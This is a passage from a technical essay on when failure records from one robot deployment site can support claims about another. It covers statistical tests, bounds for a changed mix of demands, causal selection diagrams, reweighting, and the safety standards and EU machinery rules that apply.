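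The widest gap was in a task that includes plugging in a charger, where one policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts on one robot and 28 of 60 on the other. A gap this unlikely would occur by chance in about one in 190 pairs, but the chance of finding at least one among 54 pairs is about one in four. Four of the 54 pairs differ significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Taken together, the gaps are slightly larger than chance predicts, so there may be small real differences between the robots, but they are hard to detect with 60 attempts on each.

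For the policies trained with the most robots, the two test robots never differed by more than two successes in 60. Success rates have little room to differ when nearly every attempt succeeds, so this small gap doesn't show that the failure rates are close. In the phone-packing task, each robot failed once in 60 attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.04% to 9%. One robot could therefore be failing many times as often as the other.

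In the same study, people corrected the robots during practice before the robots learned from their own experience. When the researchers did this with only one robot, success at assembling a stool fell from 63% to under 2% on the two test robots. They suggest the policy may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. If so, a test on the practice robot alone might not have revealed the problem. The same procedure raised success at arranging flowers from 36% to 86%, so the effect depends on the task. Still, it seems wise to be more cautious about a policy that technicians adjusted at A than about one trained across many places.

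### Separating noise from real differences

Suppose a company runs the same robot in ten warehouses and counts the failures in 1,000 picks at each. The table gives invented results for two such companies.

| | Failures per 1,000 picks in ten warehouses | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 6.1 |
| Company 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 19 | 26.1 |

Both companies have an average failure rate of 1%. Q is a test of homogeneity, which compares the spread of the results with the spread that chance would produce if every site had the same rate:

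Q = Σ (kᵢ − nᵢp)² / (nᵢp(1 − p)).

Here kᵢ is the number of failures at site i, nᵢ is the number of picks there, and p is the overall failure rate. If every site has the same failure rate, Q averages 9, one less than the number of sites, and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time.

Company 1's worst warehouse recorded more than twice as many failures as its best, but its warehouses vary no more than they would by chance. Sending engineers to investigate the warehouse with 14 failures would probably waste their time. For company 2, chance would produce a Q this large only about once in 500 tries, so its warehouses almost certainly differ.

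The variance of company 2's ten counts is 28.7, and chance accounts for about 9.9 of it. The remaining 18.8 implies that the true failure rates seem to spread around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points. If an eleventh warehouse is exchangeable with these ten, its failure rate could easily lie between about 0.2% and 1.8%. Ten sites give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the range may well be wider.

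This range is more useful to an assessor than the test result because it shows what to expect at a site that has no results. It doesn't show why the sites differ, and some of the spread may reflect different mixes of goods.

The calculation also assumes that picks fail independently. If failures come in bursts, for example because a lens stays dirty all morning, Q will be large even when all the sites have the same long-run rate. The engineers can check for this by splitting each site's record into days. If the failure rate at one warehouse varies as much from day to day as the rates vary between warehouses, the sites may have the same long-run rate.

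### Why finding no difference does not show agreement

Suppose the engineers at A and B each record 1,000 picks and test for a difference at the 5% level. If the true failure rate is 1% at A and 2% at B, the test will miss the difference about 55% of the time, so failing to find one doesn't show that the sites agree. The engineers would need about 3,100 picks at each site to detect this difference 90% of the time.

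An assessor who accepts "no significant difference" as evidence of agreement also gives companies a reason to collect less data. The fewer picks a company records, the less likely the test is to detect a difference, so a company could pass by recording very few.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The parties first agree on an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference in failure rate that they will treat as no difference. The engineers then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the sites. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can claim equivalence at the 5% level. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%, one for B being much worse than A and one for its being much better.)

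Suppose the margin is half a percentage point, and sites A and B each record 10 failures in 1,000 picks. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −0.73 to +0.73 points. That extends past the margin, so 1,000 picks per site are too few to establish equivalence here.

The number of picks needed at each site, if both true rates equal p and the engineers want a 90% chance of passing, is about

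n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.645)² / δ²,

where δ is the margin. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this gives about 8,600 picks per site. The interval then extends about a quarter of a point either side of the observed difference, and the observed difference itself stays within a quarter of a point of zero nine times in ten. If the parties mind only about B being worse than A, one of the two tests is enough, and about 6,800 picks per site will do.

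A test of 8,600 picks takes about 17 hours on a warehouse robot that makes 500 picks an hour. It would take about ten days on Zhou and colleagues' automated station, which makes about 850 attempts a day. The time required is probably one reason researchers say that results "line up" and seldom test for equivalence.

Even if A has a very long record, an equivalence test needs at least 4,300 picks from B. Those picks alone are enough to estimate B's failure rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, so A's record adds little. The test therefore can't help the engineers get started at a new site. It is more useful for sites that already have long records, where it can show whether warehouses judged similar have similar failure rates.

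### Hazards of one in a million

For rare failures, it is easier to think in numbers of failures than picks. In the example above, 8,600 picks at a 1% failure rate contain about 86 failures. When the margin is half the failure rate, the engineers need enough picks to expect nearly 90 failures at each site to show equivalence, however rare the failures are.

For a robot with one hazardous failure per million hours, this means about 87 million hours at each site, which would take a hundred robots running day and night about a century. Even if the parties accepted a looser margin, with B's rate between half and double A's, they would still need about 45 hazardous failures per site, or about 50 years of operation. If a company's robots had that many hazardous failures at one warehouse, fixing the causes would be more urgent than comparing it with another site.

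Usually neither site will have had a hazardous failure, and two clean records are very weak evidence that the failure rates agree. Suppose the true rate is one per hundred million hours at site A and ten times that at site B. After three million hours at each site, there is a 72% chance that neither has had a failure. Each record would then support an upper bound of about one per million hours, which is too high to show the tenfold difference.

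Driverless taxis are a more promising source of hazard rates by site, since one fleet can work in several cities and cover long distances, and its crashes are hard to overlook. Even so, if the taxis have one injury crash per million miles, showing that two cities' rates differ by less than 0.5 per million miles takes about 87 million miles in each city. Counting minor scrapes as well would reduce the mileage needed, but cities with similar scrape rates may still have different injury rates.

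Many crashes happen because another driver hits the taxi, so a city with worse drivers can have a higher crash rate than another city even if the taxi's software behaves equally well in both. Comparing the taxis with human drivers in the same city partly corrects for this, but it measures relative safety rather than how often the taxis injure people. A taxi could be twice as safe as the local drivers in both cities and still injure people much more often in one.

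### How to test a similarity measure

Suppose company 2 has a formula for the distance between warehouses, based on site attributes or embeddings, and wants to know whether it is any use. The ten warehouses can provide a test. The engineers set one warehouse aside and predict its failure rate from the other nine, giving more weight to the more similar ones:

predicted rate at i = Σ wᵢⱼrⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ/h).

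Here rⱼ is the failure rate at warehouse j, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between warehouses i and j, and h controls how quickly a warehouse's influence fades with distance. They do this for each warehouse in turn and average the errors.

A similarity measure is worth using only if it predicts failure rates better than a simple baseline, which assumes each warehouse will match the average of the other nine. For company 2, that baseline is wrong by 0.47 percentage points on average. No measure can be expected to reduce the error to zero, because the measured rates are noisy. With 1,000 picks per site, even someone who knew every true rate would mispredict the measured rates by about 0.25 points on average.

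For company 1, the simple prediction is off by only 0.22 points, which is as good as anyone could expect. Its sites have no real differences in failure rate to predict, so no similarity measure could improve on that prediction. Testing a similarity measure therefore requires sites whose failure rates really differ.

The engineers can also express a prediction's value as the number of picks at the new warehouse that would estimate its failure rate equally well. The true rates of company 2's warehouses have a standard deviation of 0.43 points, so predicting the new rate from their average is about as accurate as estimating it from 530 picks, even if the other warehouses have made millions. If the similarity measure cut the remaining spread in half, the prediction would be as accurate as an estimate from about 2,100 picks. That would save about three hours of testing at 500 picks an hour, so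 a good similarity measure is only modestly useful for ordinary task failures.

Some researchers might prefer to compare pairs of sites and check whether failure rates differ more between sites that are further apart. Ten sites give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so the sample is much smaller than it looks. A warehouse with unusual lighting and an unusually high failure rate, for example, would appear in nine of the 45 pairs. A correlation of 0.3 would be significant with 45 independent points, but with ten it would need to be 0.63. One solution is the Mantel test, in which the analyst keeps the distances fixed, shuffles the failure rates among the ten sites thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

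Ten sites allow only a rough judgment of the measure. A worthless measure with an even chance of beating the fleet average at each warehouse would do so at eight or more of the ten about 5.5% of the time, and at nine or more about 1% of the time. To pass a 5% test, the measure must therefore beat the average at nine or more. Even that threshold is slightly too lenient, because the ten predictions share most of their data and so are not fully independent.

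The engineers should fix the distance formula, the weights and h before they look at the failure rates, or choose them again for each test using only the nine remaining warehouses, because RoboART's accuracy depended heavily on such settings. They should also leave out a whole warehouse each time, not a random tenth of all picks. Otherwise the test would use picks from a warehouse to predict other picks from the same warehouse, and the measure would look more accurate than it would be at a new site.

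A company's existing sites may be a poor sample of the sites it will want to judge. Companies tend to install robots first where they expect them to work well, so the existing warehouses may all be tidy and well lit. A similarity measure that works among them is still untested for a cluttered one. Underestimating a site's failure rate is generally more dangerous than overestimating it, so assessors should ask for the worst underestimate as well as the average error.

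These comparisons require measured failure rates, so they can validate a similarity measure only for events that happen fairly often. For example, a measure that predicts dropped packages well is still untested for collisions, which are rarer.

### Can near misses or human takeovers stand in for rare events?

Because hazardous failures are so rare, a natural alternative is to count something more common that seems related to them, such as near misses. A site might have a hundred near misses for every hazardous failure, which would make comparisons between sites much easier.

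The difficulty is that the hazard rate is a product:

hazardous failures per hour = near misses per hour × share of near misses that become hazardous failures.

Suppose site A has 100 near misses per million hours and 1% of them become hazardous failures, or one per million hours. Site B has 50 near misses per million hours, but many of them happen at a blind corner, where people have less time to step back, and 10% become hazardous failures, or five per million hours. B would look twice as safe as A if we compared only near misses, but its hazardous failure rate is five times A's.

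To use near misses as a substitute for hazardous failures, the engineers have to show that about the same share of near misses become hazardous failures at both sites. Measuring that share by counting would take dozens of hazardous failures at each site, which they don't have. Sometimes they can use physics instead. If sensors record the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person, and the engineers have measured the braking distance on each floor, they can calculate which near misses would have ended in contact had the person been half a meter closer. This seems much more defensible than counting what the staff at each site call a near miss.

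Human takeovers are a weaker substitute because, like the disengagements of self-driving cars, they depend on the person as well as the robot. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six people operated the robots by remote control for comparison. When packing a phone, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others each succeeded in 19 of 20. Skill at remote control differs from readiness to intervene, but if supervisors vary even half as much in when they step in, takeover rates at A and B could depend more on the staff than on the robots.

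Automatic counts avoid this problem because they work the same way at every site and don't depend on anyone's judgment. Ahn and colleagues built counters into their robots' software that record each time a joint exceeds its limits for position, speed or current. But these counters measure strain on the robot, not danger to people. An arm could sweep through an occupied walkway at a permitted speed without triggering any of them.

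Substitutes can still reveal problems that success rates miss. Chen and colleagues report that unstable control signals from a policy called DM0 caused erratic movements that people had to watch closely or interrupt. Such movements might only lower the score in a simulator, but on a real robot they can cause unsafe contact. If a robot that moved smoothly at site A started to jerk at site B, engineers would have good reason to stop relying on A's record, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

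Near misses and similar counts are therefore better evidence that two sites differ than that they agree. If near misses are ten times as frequent at B as at A, the engineers would need a very good explanation to justify applying A's hazard record to B. If they are equally frequent, the hazard rates may be equal too, but the engineers still need a reason to think that near misses are no more likely to lead to injury at B than at A.

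## What can be claimed when two sites pose the same demands in different proportions?

If sites A and B differ only in their mix of demands, the engineers can apply A's record to B after correcting for the difference in mix. The correction can be large if a kind of demand that is common at B was rare at A.

### Operational profiles

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe an operational design domain as an operational profile without the frequencies. The domain might state that a robot may meet transparent packages, and the profile adds that they make up 2% of its picks. If demand class i makes up a share pᵢ of the work and the robot fails on a fraction qᵢ of that class, its overall failure rate is

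p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ.

Suppose a third warehouse, C, has recorded 50,000 picks. The robot failed on 20 of 1,000 transparent packages (2%) and on 49 of 49,000 others (0.1%), which gives an overall failure rate of 0.14%. At B, transparent packages make up 10% of the work, so the same robot should fail on 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.29% of its picks. The engineers can get these shares from B's order records before the robot arrives.

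The 3,000 picks at A included no failures, so the same calculation would predict none at B. The engineers need an upper bound instead.

### A bound for the new mix

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) derives this confidence bound for systems whose tests contained a different mix of demands from their actual work. Bishop and Povyakalo had nuclear protection systems in mind, but the mathematics is the same for robots.

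Let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i. The chance of a record without failures is (1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × …, which is at most e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …). For 95% confidence, the engineers reject any combination of failure rates that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The combinations that remain all satisfy

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.

The bound for B is the highest overall failure rate that any of these combinations would produce there. It helps to think of the 3 as a budget. Raising the failure rate of class i by 0.01 costs 0.01 × nᵢ and adds 0.01 × pᵢ to the failure rate at B. The worst combination therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ, and the bound is 3 times that ratio. If N is the total number of tests, we can also write it as

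bound at B = (3/N) × the largest value of (share at B / share in the tests).

The first factor is the ordinary bound for a clean record. The second is the price of the change in mix.

Of the 3,000 picks at A, 60 (2%) involved transparent packages. At B the share is 10%, so the ratio of B's share to A's is 5 for transparent packages and 0.92 for all others. The bound on the failure rate rises fivefold, from 0.1% at A to 0.5% at B. In the worst case, the robot fails on 5% of transparent packages and never on anything else. It would then fail on 0.5% of all picks at B, but would still have nearly a 5% chance of picking all 60 transparent packages at A without a failure.

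The engineers would get the same bound from 600 clean picks in B's proportions. They can draw at most 600 picks with that mix from A's record, using all 60 transparent packages and 540 of the others, so the remaining 2,400 picks don't improve the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo note that earlier researchers had suggested discarding tests that don't fit the new profile, without formally justifying it.

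The bound at B is 0.005 because 60 picks are too few to show that transparent packages are no harder than the rest. They may be no harder, so the bound doesn't predict that the robot will fail five times as often at B. The bound also never improves when the work gets easier, because a clean record doesn't show which packages are difficult. If a new site handled no transparent packages, the largest ratio would be 100/98, and the bound would still be about 0.001.

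One could also calculate a 95% bound for each class separately and average the bounds using B's shares. This is more pessimistic because it assumes the robot was lucky in every class at once. With five classes, the bound would be five times as high even if the mix stayed the same.

### Where to add tests

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which a rare class raises the bound much more. A system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only six of the tests (0.2%) are from the rarest class, which makes up 10.2% of real demands. The formula multiplies the bound by 51, from 0.001 to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, about 40 times the original. The two results differ because the exponential approximation is crude for a class with only six tests, although it always errs on the side of caution.

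With 300 extra tests of the rare class, its growth to 10.2% would no longer raise the bound. The worst ten-point change would then be a class growing from 7.8% to 17.8%, which would multiply the bound by only 2.3. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, or 1,500 in total, the bound would stay at 0.001 as long as no class grew by more than ten points.

To reach a bound of 0.001 at B, the robot needs 300 clean picks of transparent packages, 240 more than it has made at A. Waiting for those to come up in normal work would take another 12,000 picks at A or about 2,400 at B. If the engineers instead bring in a varied load of transparent packages and test the robot only on those, they need just 240 picks, which take about half an hour at 500 picks an hour. It therefore seems sensible to compare the two profiles first and test the class with the largest ratio.

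Sometimes the engineers don't know the new mix but can still set a limit on each class's share. If no class will exceed 30% of the work at any future site, 900 clean picks in every class support a bound of 0.001. With 3,000 in every class, the same bound holds for any mix of those classes.

Testing every class equally can also find faults better than ordinary operation does. Zhao and colleagues compare the two for a fault that affects only part of one class. With five classes, equal testing is more likely to expose the fault if that class makes up less than a fifth of the normal work, and ordinary operation is more likely to expose it if the share is larger.

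Extra tests are much harder to arrange for hazardous failures. Suppose a mobile robot at A has crossed aisles three million times without a hazardous failure, and a person was in the aisle on 0.1% of those crossings. At B, a person is in the aisle on 5% of crossings. The upper bound on the hazardous failure rate rises from one per million crossings to 50 per million, as if the robot had made only 60,000 crossings. To get back to one per million, the robot would need 150,000 failure-free crossings with a person in the aisle, and it has only 3,000. The engineers could stage the rest with dummies, but they would have to argue that the robot reacts to a dummy as it does to a person.

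### When the mix keeps changing

B may also ship far more transparent packages before Christmas than in March. The engineers can recalculate the bound each month from the order records without collecting new failure data, because the shares and the test results are separate terms in the formula.

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, uses the same separation for self-driving vehicles. The method estimates each vehicle's operational profile from the miles that vehicle has driven, and the failure rate in each driving condition from the whole fleet's record. It is Bayesian and can use records that contain failures. In Popov's example, the initial expected failure rate is five times as high in the hardest of five conditions as in the easiest. Two vehicles with identical software could therefore have very different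 risks if they drive in different conditions, and a fleet average would not show their owners this difference.

Popov invented the figures because the American, British and German accident databases he examined were not detailed enough. He also points out that fleet data may be of limited use in a region with conditions, such as polar weather, that no vehicle in the fleet has driven in.

### What the bound assumes

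The bound requires that every class at B also appeared at A. If 1% of the packages at B come in mesh bags and A never handled one, A's record can't rule out that the robot drops them all. The bound for B then can't be lower than 0.01, however many other packages the robot has picked.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 60 transparent packages at A came in six batches of ten identical items, and the robot either handles every item in a batch or drops them all. The engineers then have only six independent results, and the bound for B rises from 0.005 to about 0.04. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious bounds for engineers who can't rule out such links between tests.

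The most doubtful assumption is usually that the failure rate within each class is the same at both sites. Suppose the robot fails on 1% of transparent packages in even light and on 20% in glare. A has no glare, so the robot will more likely than not pick 60 transparent packages there without a failure. B handles the same transparent packages, and the engineers know exactly that they make up a tenth of the work. But a skylight causes glare on half of them, so the robot fails on 10.5% of the transparent packages at B. These failures alone give B an overall failure rate of about 0.0105, twice the supposed upper bound.

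The engineers can split the class into transparent packages in even light and transparent packages in glare. The failure rate within each new class is more likely to be the same at both sites. But picks in glare make up 5% of the work at B and none at A, so the bound rises to at least 0.05. Splitting a class can never lower the bound, because the ratio for the whole class lies between the ratios for its parts. An engineer who wants a good result therefore has an incentive to use broad classes, and an assessor should ask why the classes are not narrower.

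Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, tried to replace hand-drawn classes with segments of the program's code. He counted how often each segment ran under the old and new profiles, and rescaled the bound by the average ratio between the two, giving longer segments more weight. He tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the tests used mostly mid-range inputs and the new profile mostly extreme ones, the bound rose 346-fold, because the tests had seldom reached the code that handles extremes. When the tests covered the input range evenly, neither of the other two profiles raised the bound by more than 21%.

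This would not work for most learned policies. A typical neural network performs the same calculations on every frame, so the counts would be identical at A and B, and the bound would stay the same even if B were full of glare. Bishop acknowledges that a segment's failure rate can change while its execution rate does not, but his method assumes this doesn't happen. The method is better suited to the conventional software around a policy, such as the routines that recover from a dropped package.

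### Stating which mechanisms may differ

Engineers need a way to decide which classes will have the same failure rate at both sites. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) offer a notation for this called the selection diagram. It is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a square for each mechanism that may differ between the two sites.

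A small diagram for picking has four variables: package type, lighting, image clarity and the result of the pick. Package type and lighting both have arrows to image clarity, since clear plastic and glare each make a package harder to see. Image clarity has an arrow to the result. So does package type, because some packages are slippery or heavy however well the camera sees them. The engineers then add squares to show where A and B may differ:

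- If the only square points to package type, the sites differ just in their mix. The failure rate for each type is the same at both, and the engineers can use the bound above.
- If another square points to lighting, the rate for each type may differ. But the rate for each combination of type and image clarity is still the same, because in this diagram lighting affects the result only through clarity. The engineers can measure how common each combination is at B with a camera and no robot.
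- If a square points to the result itself, for example because B's conveyor shakes packages as the gripper closes, even those combinations may have different rates. The engineers have to count failures at B.

Leaving a square out of the diagram makes a claim that somebody has to defend. In a later paper, *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) stress that the omission amounts to assuming that the mechanism is the same in both places. They observe that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". With a diagram, the engineers have to state their assumptions publicly too, and an assessor can go through them arrow by arrow.

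The data often can't show which diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York. People's response to the treatment depends on their age, which nobody recorded, but the trial did record their language skills, which are related to age. The two cities differ in language skills. If this is because their residents differ in age, the doctors have to adjust the results, but if New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier, the results apply unchanged and adjusting them would introduce an error. The recorded data could look the same in both cases.

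A label such as "fragile" can cause the same problem in a warehouse. B may label more packages fragile because it ships more glass, or because its staff use the label more freely. The engineers should correct for the difference only in the first case. They can tell which case it is by opening some boxes, but not by comparing how often each site uses the label.

### Reweighting by density ratios

Engineers can also correct for the mix without defining any classes. They give each recorded demand x at A a weight, called a density ratio:

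w(x) = how common demands like x are at B / how common they are at A.

Here x can be a camera frame or a list of measurements. The estimated failure rate at B is the total weight of A's failures divided by the number of A's demands. If x is just the package type, this is the same as the calculation for warehouse C. Weighting has an advantage when x contains many measurements and no one knows how to divide the demands into classes.

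Importance sampling uses the same weights. Testers deliberately choose dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then give those results less weight to compensate. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) notes that its version of the method does not depend on the type of robot but is sensitive to the distributions of conditions in testing and in real use. Testers know the first distribution because they choose it, but engineers comparing two warehouses have to estimate both from recordings, often by training a classifier to tell the sites apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of frames from each site and gives a frame from A a probability c of coming from B, the frame's estimated weight is c/(1 − c).

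An irrelevant difference, such as a logo on B's walls, can spoil this estimate as well as the proxy A-distance. If the classifier can tell which site every frame came from, c is close to 0 for all frames from A, and nearly all the weights vanish. A causal diagram can help by showing which features affect the result and which the engineers should leave out. But if nobody thinks of the shaking conveyor, the diagram will lack that square and will seem to justify a transfer that fails.

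Reweighting also fails when B has conditions that A lacks. If A's record contains no frames with forklifts, there are none to weight, so the estimate omits them. Even with perfect weights, the estimate can be wrong if a demand that looks the same at both sites is harder at B for a reason that x doesn't include. The bound also assumes that x includes any such reason, but it does rise when a known class has no tests.

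With a clean record, the estimate is zero whatever the weights. The *effective sample size*, a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample contains, is not a number of clean picks, though engineers may be tempted to use it as one. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 3,000 picks at A and the mix at B, it is about 2,260. Using that as the number of clean picks would give a bound of 0.0013 instead of 0.005.

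This shortcut is the same as a formula by Ehrenberger that Bishop and Povyakalo reject as too optimistic. It averages the ratios pᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by the shares at B, whereas the correct bound uses the largest ratio. In their five-class example, they report that the formula gives a bound of 0.002, although as printed it gives 0.006. The correct bound is 0.040. A robot that fails on 5% of transparent packages would exceed the shortcut's limit at B almost fourfold, yet would have a nearly one-in-twenty chance of producing a clean record at A.

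## What do standards require before evidence from another site counts?

Even if the engineers have corrected A's record for the mix of demands at B, safety rules require more before they can switch the robot on there. The rules give different duties to the maker of the robot; the *integrator*, who combines it with grippers, conveyors and fences into a working installation; and the user, who runs the installation. Only some of what each one shows at A carries over to B.

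### What carries over with an industrial robot

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for robot manufacturers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), is for integrators. The United States adopts the standard as R15.06, whose 2025 version follows the 2025 ISO edition.

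Part 2 applies to a "robot application", which includes the goods and the task program as well as the robot, so an identical arm that handles different goods at B may be a different application. ISO explains that the sources of hazards are often unique to each application, and that applications of the same kind can carry different risks. For example, a small, hot metal bolt is harmful, while a large box of paper tissues is harmless. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a particular application as safe for working alongside people.

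Evidence about the reliability of safety equipment transfers best between sites. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says the earlier rules required "performance level d" for all safety-related control functions. The new edition gives each function its own default level, which the designer can replace after a thorough risk assessment. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Makers calculate this from the components' failure rates, the share of faults that the system detects by itself, and whether a second channel can take over, rather than by running robots for years without a failure.

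This figure also holds at B if the temperature and other conditions there stay within what the components can tolerate. But it covers only faults in the safety equipment, so it leaves out the risk from B's blind corner, where even a working scanner can't detect anything around the bend.

Other results from A are useful at B only as inputs to a new calculation. ISO 13855, on which Part 2 relies, gives the distance at which a scanner has to detect an approaching person:

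S = K × T + C.

K is the person's approach speed, usually 1.6 m/s for walking, T is the time the system needs to detect the person and stop, and C is an allowance for arms reaching past the edge of the detection zone. If T is 0.5 seconds at A, K × T is 0.8 m. If heavier goods at B raise T to 0.8 seconds, K × T is about 1.3 m. An integrator who copied the scanner settings from A would make the zone at B about half a meter too short, even if the robot had run at A for many hours without hurting anyone.

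Part 2 has requirements for layout, lighting and environmental conditions, and for checking guards and safety settings. An integrator could record the first three on ASTM's form. Part 2 doesn't cover hazards from severe conditions outside the maker's specifications, such as use in a freezer. The user also receives a handbook, which has to explain the whole installation, its intended use and its limits, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A's handbook is a good place for B's engineers to start looking for differences.

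### Robots that move, and robots in homes

Part 2 does not cover the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile platform. ISO 3691-4 (current edition 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks. It divides the floor into zones according to the clearance around the truck and who may enter. If B has an aisle narrower than any at A, a truck may need slower speeds and extra warnings there, so somebody has to survey and mark out the floor at each site. The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, with one part each for makers, integrators and users.

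The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and its revision widens the scope to service robots. A home robot usually has no integrator to inspect each home, so the maker has to anticipate stairs, rugs, pets and children without seeing the homes. The maker's description of the intended use therefore matters much more than it does in a warehouse.

None of these standards seems to define when two sites are similar. Instead, they mostly have the integrator or user check each installation.

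### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes much of this division of labor directly binding law from 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German accident insurers, notes that manufacturers must apply the older Machinery Directive through 19 January 2027 and can at no point choose between the two.

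Under the Regulation, a bare robot arm generally counts as partly completed machinery. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and declares which requirements the arm meets. Whoever completes the machine and sells it, or puts it into service for their own use, counts as its manufacturer. This includes a warehouse that builds its own picking cell. The manufacturer must assess the risks, keep technical documents, declare that the machine conforms and attach the CE mark.

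The risk assessment starts from the machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The machine must be safe under those conditions when people install, maintain and use it properly. If site B falls within the intended use, the manufacturer's assessment covers it in principle, but an intended use, like an operational design domain, sets only outer limits.

The Regulation lets evidence carry over between machines. In a type examination, an independent body examines a design, and the manufacturer then has to show that further machines match it. There is no equivalent for buildings, so a certificate can show that the robots at A and B are the same without showing that the two warehouses are alike.

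The user's duties come mostly from other laws. The Regulation lets member states set rules to protect people during installation and use, as long as these don't require incompatible changes to the machine. Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment requires employers to have equipment inspected after assembly "at a new site or in a new location" if its safety depends on how it is installed. This is the closest thing to a legal duty triggered by moving from site A to site B. The inspection must show that the equipment is installed correctly and works properly, which takes much less evidence than estimating a rate of rare failures.

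### What the Regulation asks of learning machines

The European Union does not allow machines to change their own safety settings as they learn if the change could create a hazard. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space. In their risk assessments, manufacturers must include hazards they can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

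If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, the manufacturer needs an outside body to assess it. This requirement may not apply to a picking policy that only moves packages, if a conventional scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear how the rule applies to a policy that the manufacturer trains and then freezes.

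Someone who updates a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties if the update is a "substantial modification", but the definition is narrow. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Suppose staff at B retrain the policy on their own goods, and the arm starts to swing wide and trigger the scanner ten times as often. If the existing scanner still provides enough protection, the retraining probably doesn't meet the definition, even though A's record now describes a different policy from the one B runs.

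The Regulation requires records that could help with comparisons between sites. Machines must be able to log new versions of safety software for five years, and self-evolving machines must keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. But these records are only for manufacturers to show authorities, on request, that the machine conforms, and nobody has to calculate failure rates for A and B from them.

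These rules are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the corresponding requirements will go into the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission has until August 2028 to write them, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, which gives the European Trade Union Confederation's view.

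The unions fear that workers will have weaker protection until then. They say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations on, for example, data governance and quality management. That seems largely right, although the regulation's rules on self-evolving machines do cover learning. The unions also want makers to prove that such systems work reliably "in real working conditions", which is very close to what the engineers at B need. Unless the new text specifies whose working conditions count, a maker could still offer results from A as proof.

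### How other industries accept evidence from elsewhere

Other industries have long had to decide when a product's past record counts in a new place. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, offers two routes. For statistical testing of systems that act only on rare demands, Bishop and Povyakalo list five assumptions in the standard:

- The tests follow the same distribution as the demands in operation.
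- The tests are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- An adequate mechanism detects any failure.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- None of the tests fails.

Assessors of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. By the usual calculation, 5,000 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below about 0.0009. The calculation's assumptions suit this kind of system fairly well. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so its software starts from the same state every time, and it is easy to see whether it shut the reactor down. The assumptions suit a mobile robot less well, because it starts each aisle crossing wherever the last one left it and may pass dangerously close to someone without anybody noticing.

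The second route is *proven in use*, which relies on past operation instead of special tests. The previous conditions must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and engineers must analyze and test the effect of any differences. Under the standard's guidance, one form of field experience requires ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of service, all with an unchanged specification. Requiring different applications is useful for robots, because ten warehouses can expose problems that ten times as many hours at A would not. The hours alone are weak evidence, since 100,000 hours without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 30 failures per million hours.

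DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, accepts *product service history* as one kind of evidence. The applicant must show that the past use is relevant, that people reported problems reliably, and that any software changes were controlled. In railways, EN 50129 provides for *cross-acceptance*, in which one authority accepts a product that another has already approved. Under a 2007 guide from the European standards body CENELEC, engineers start with a credible safety case for the original, or "native", railway. They then describe the target railway, list the differences, adapt the product or its procedures, and show that the adaptations control the risks.

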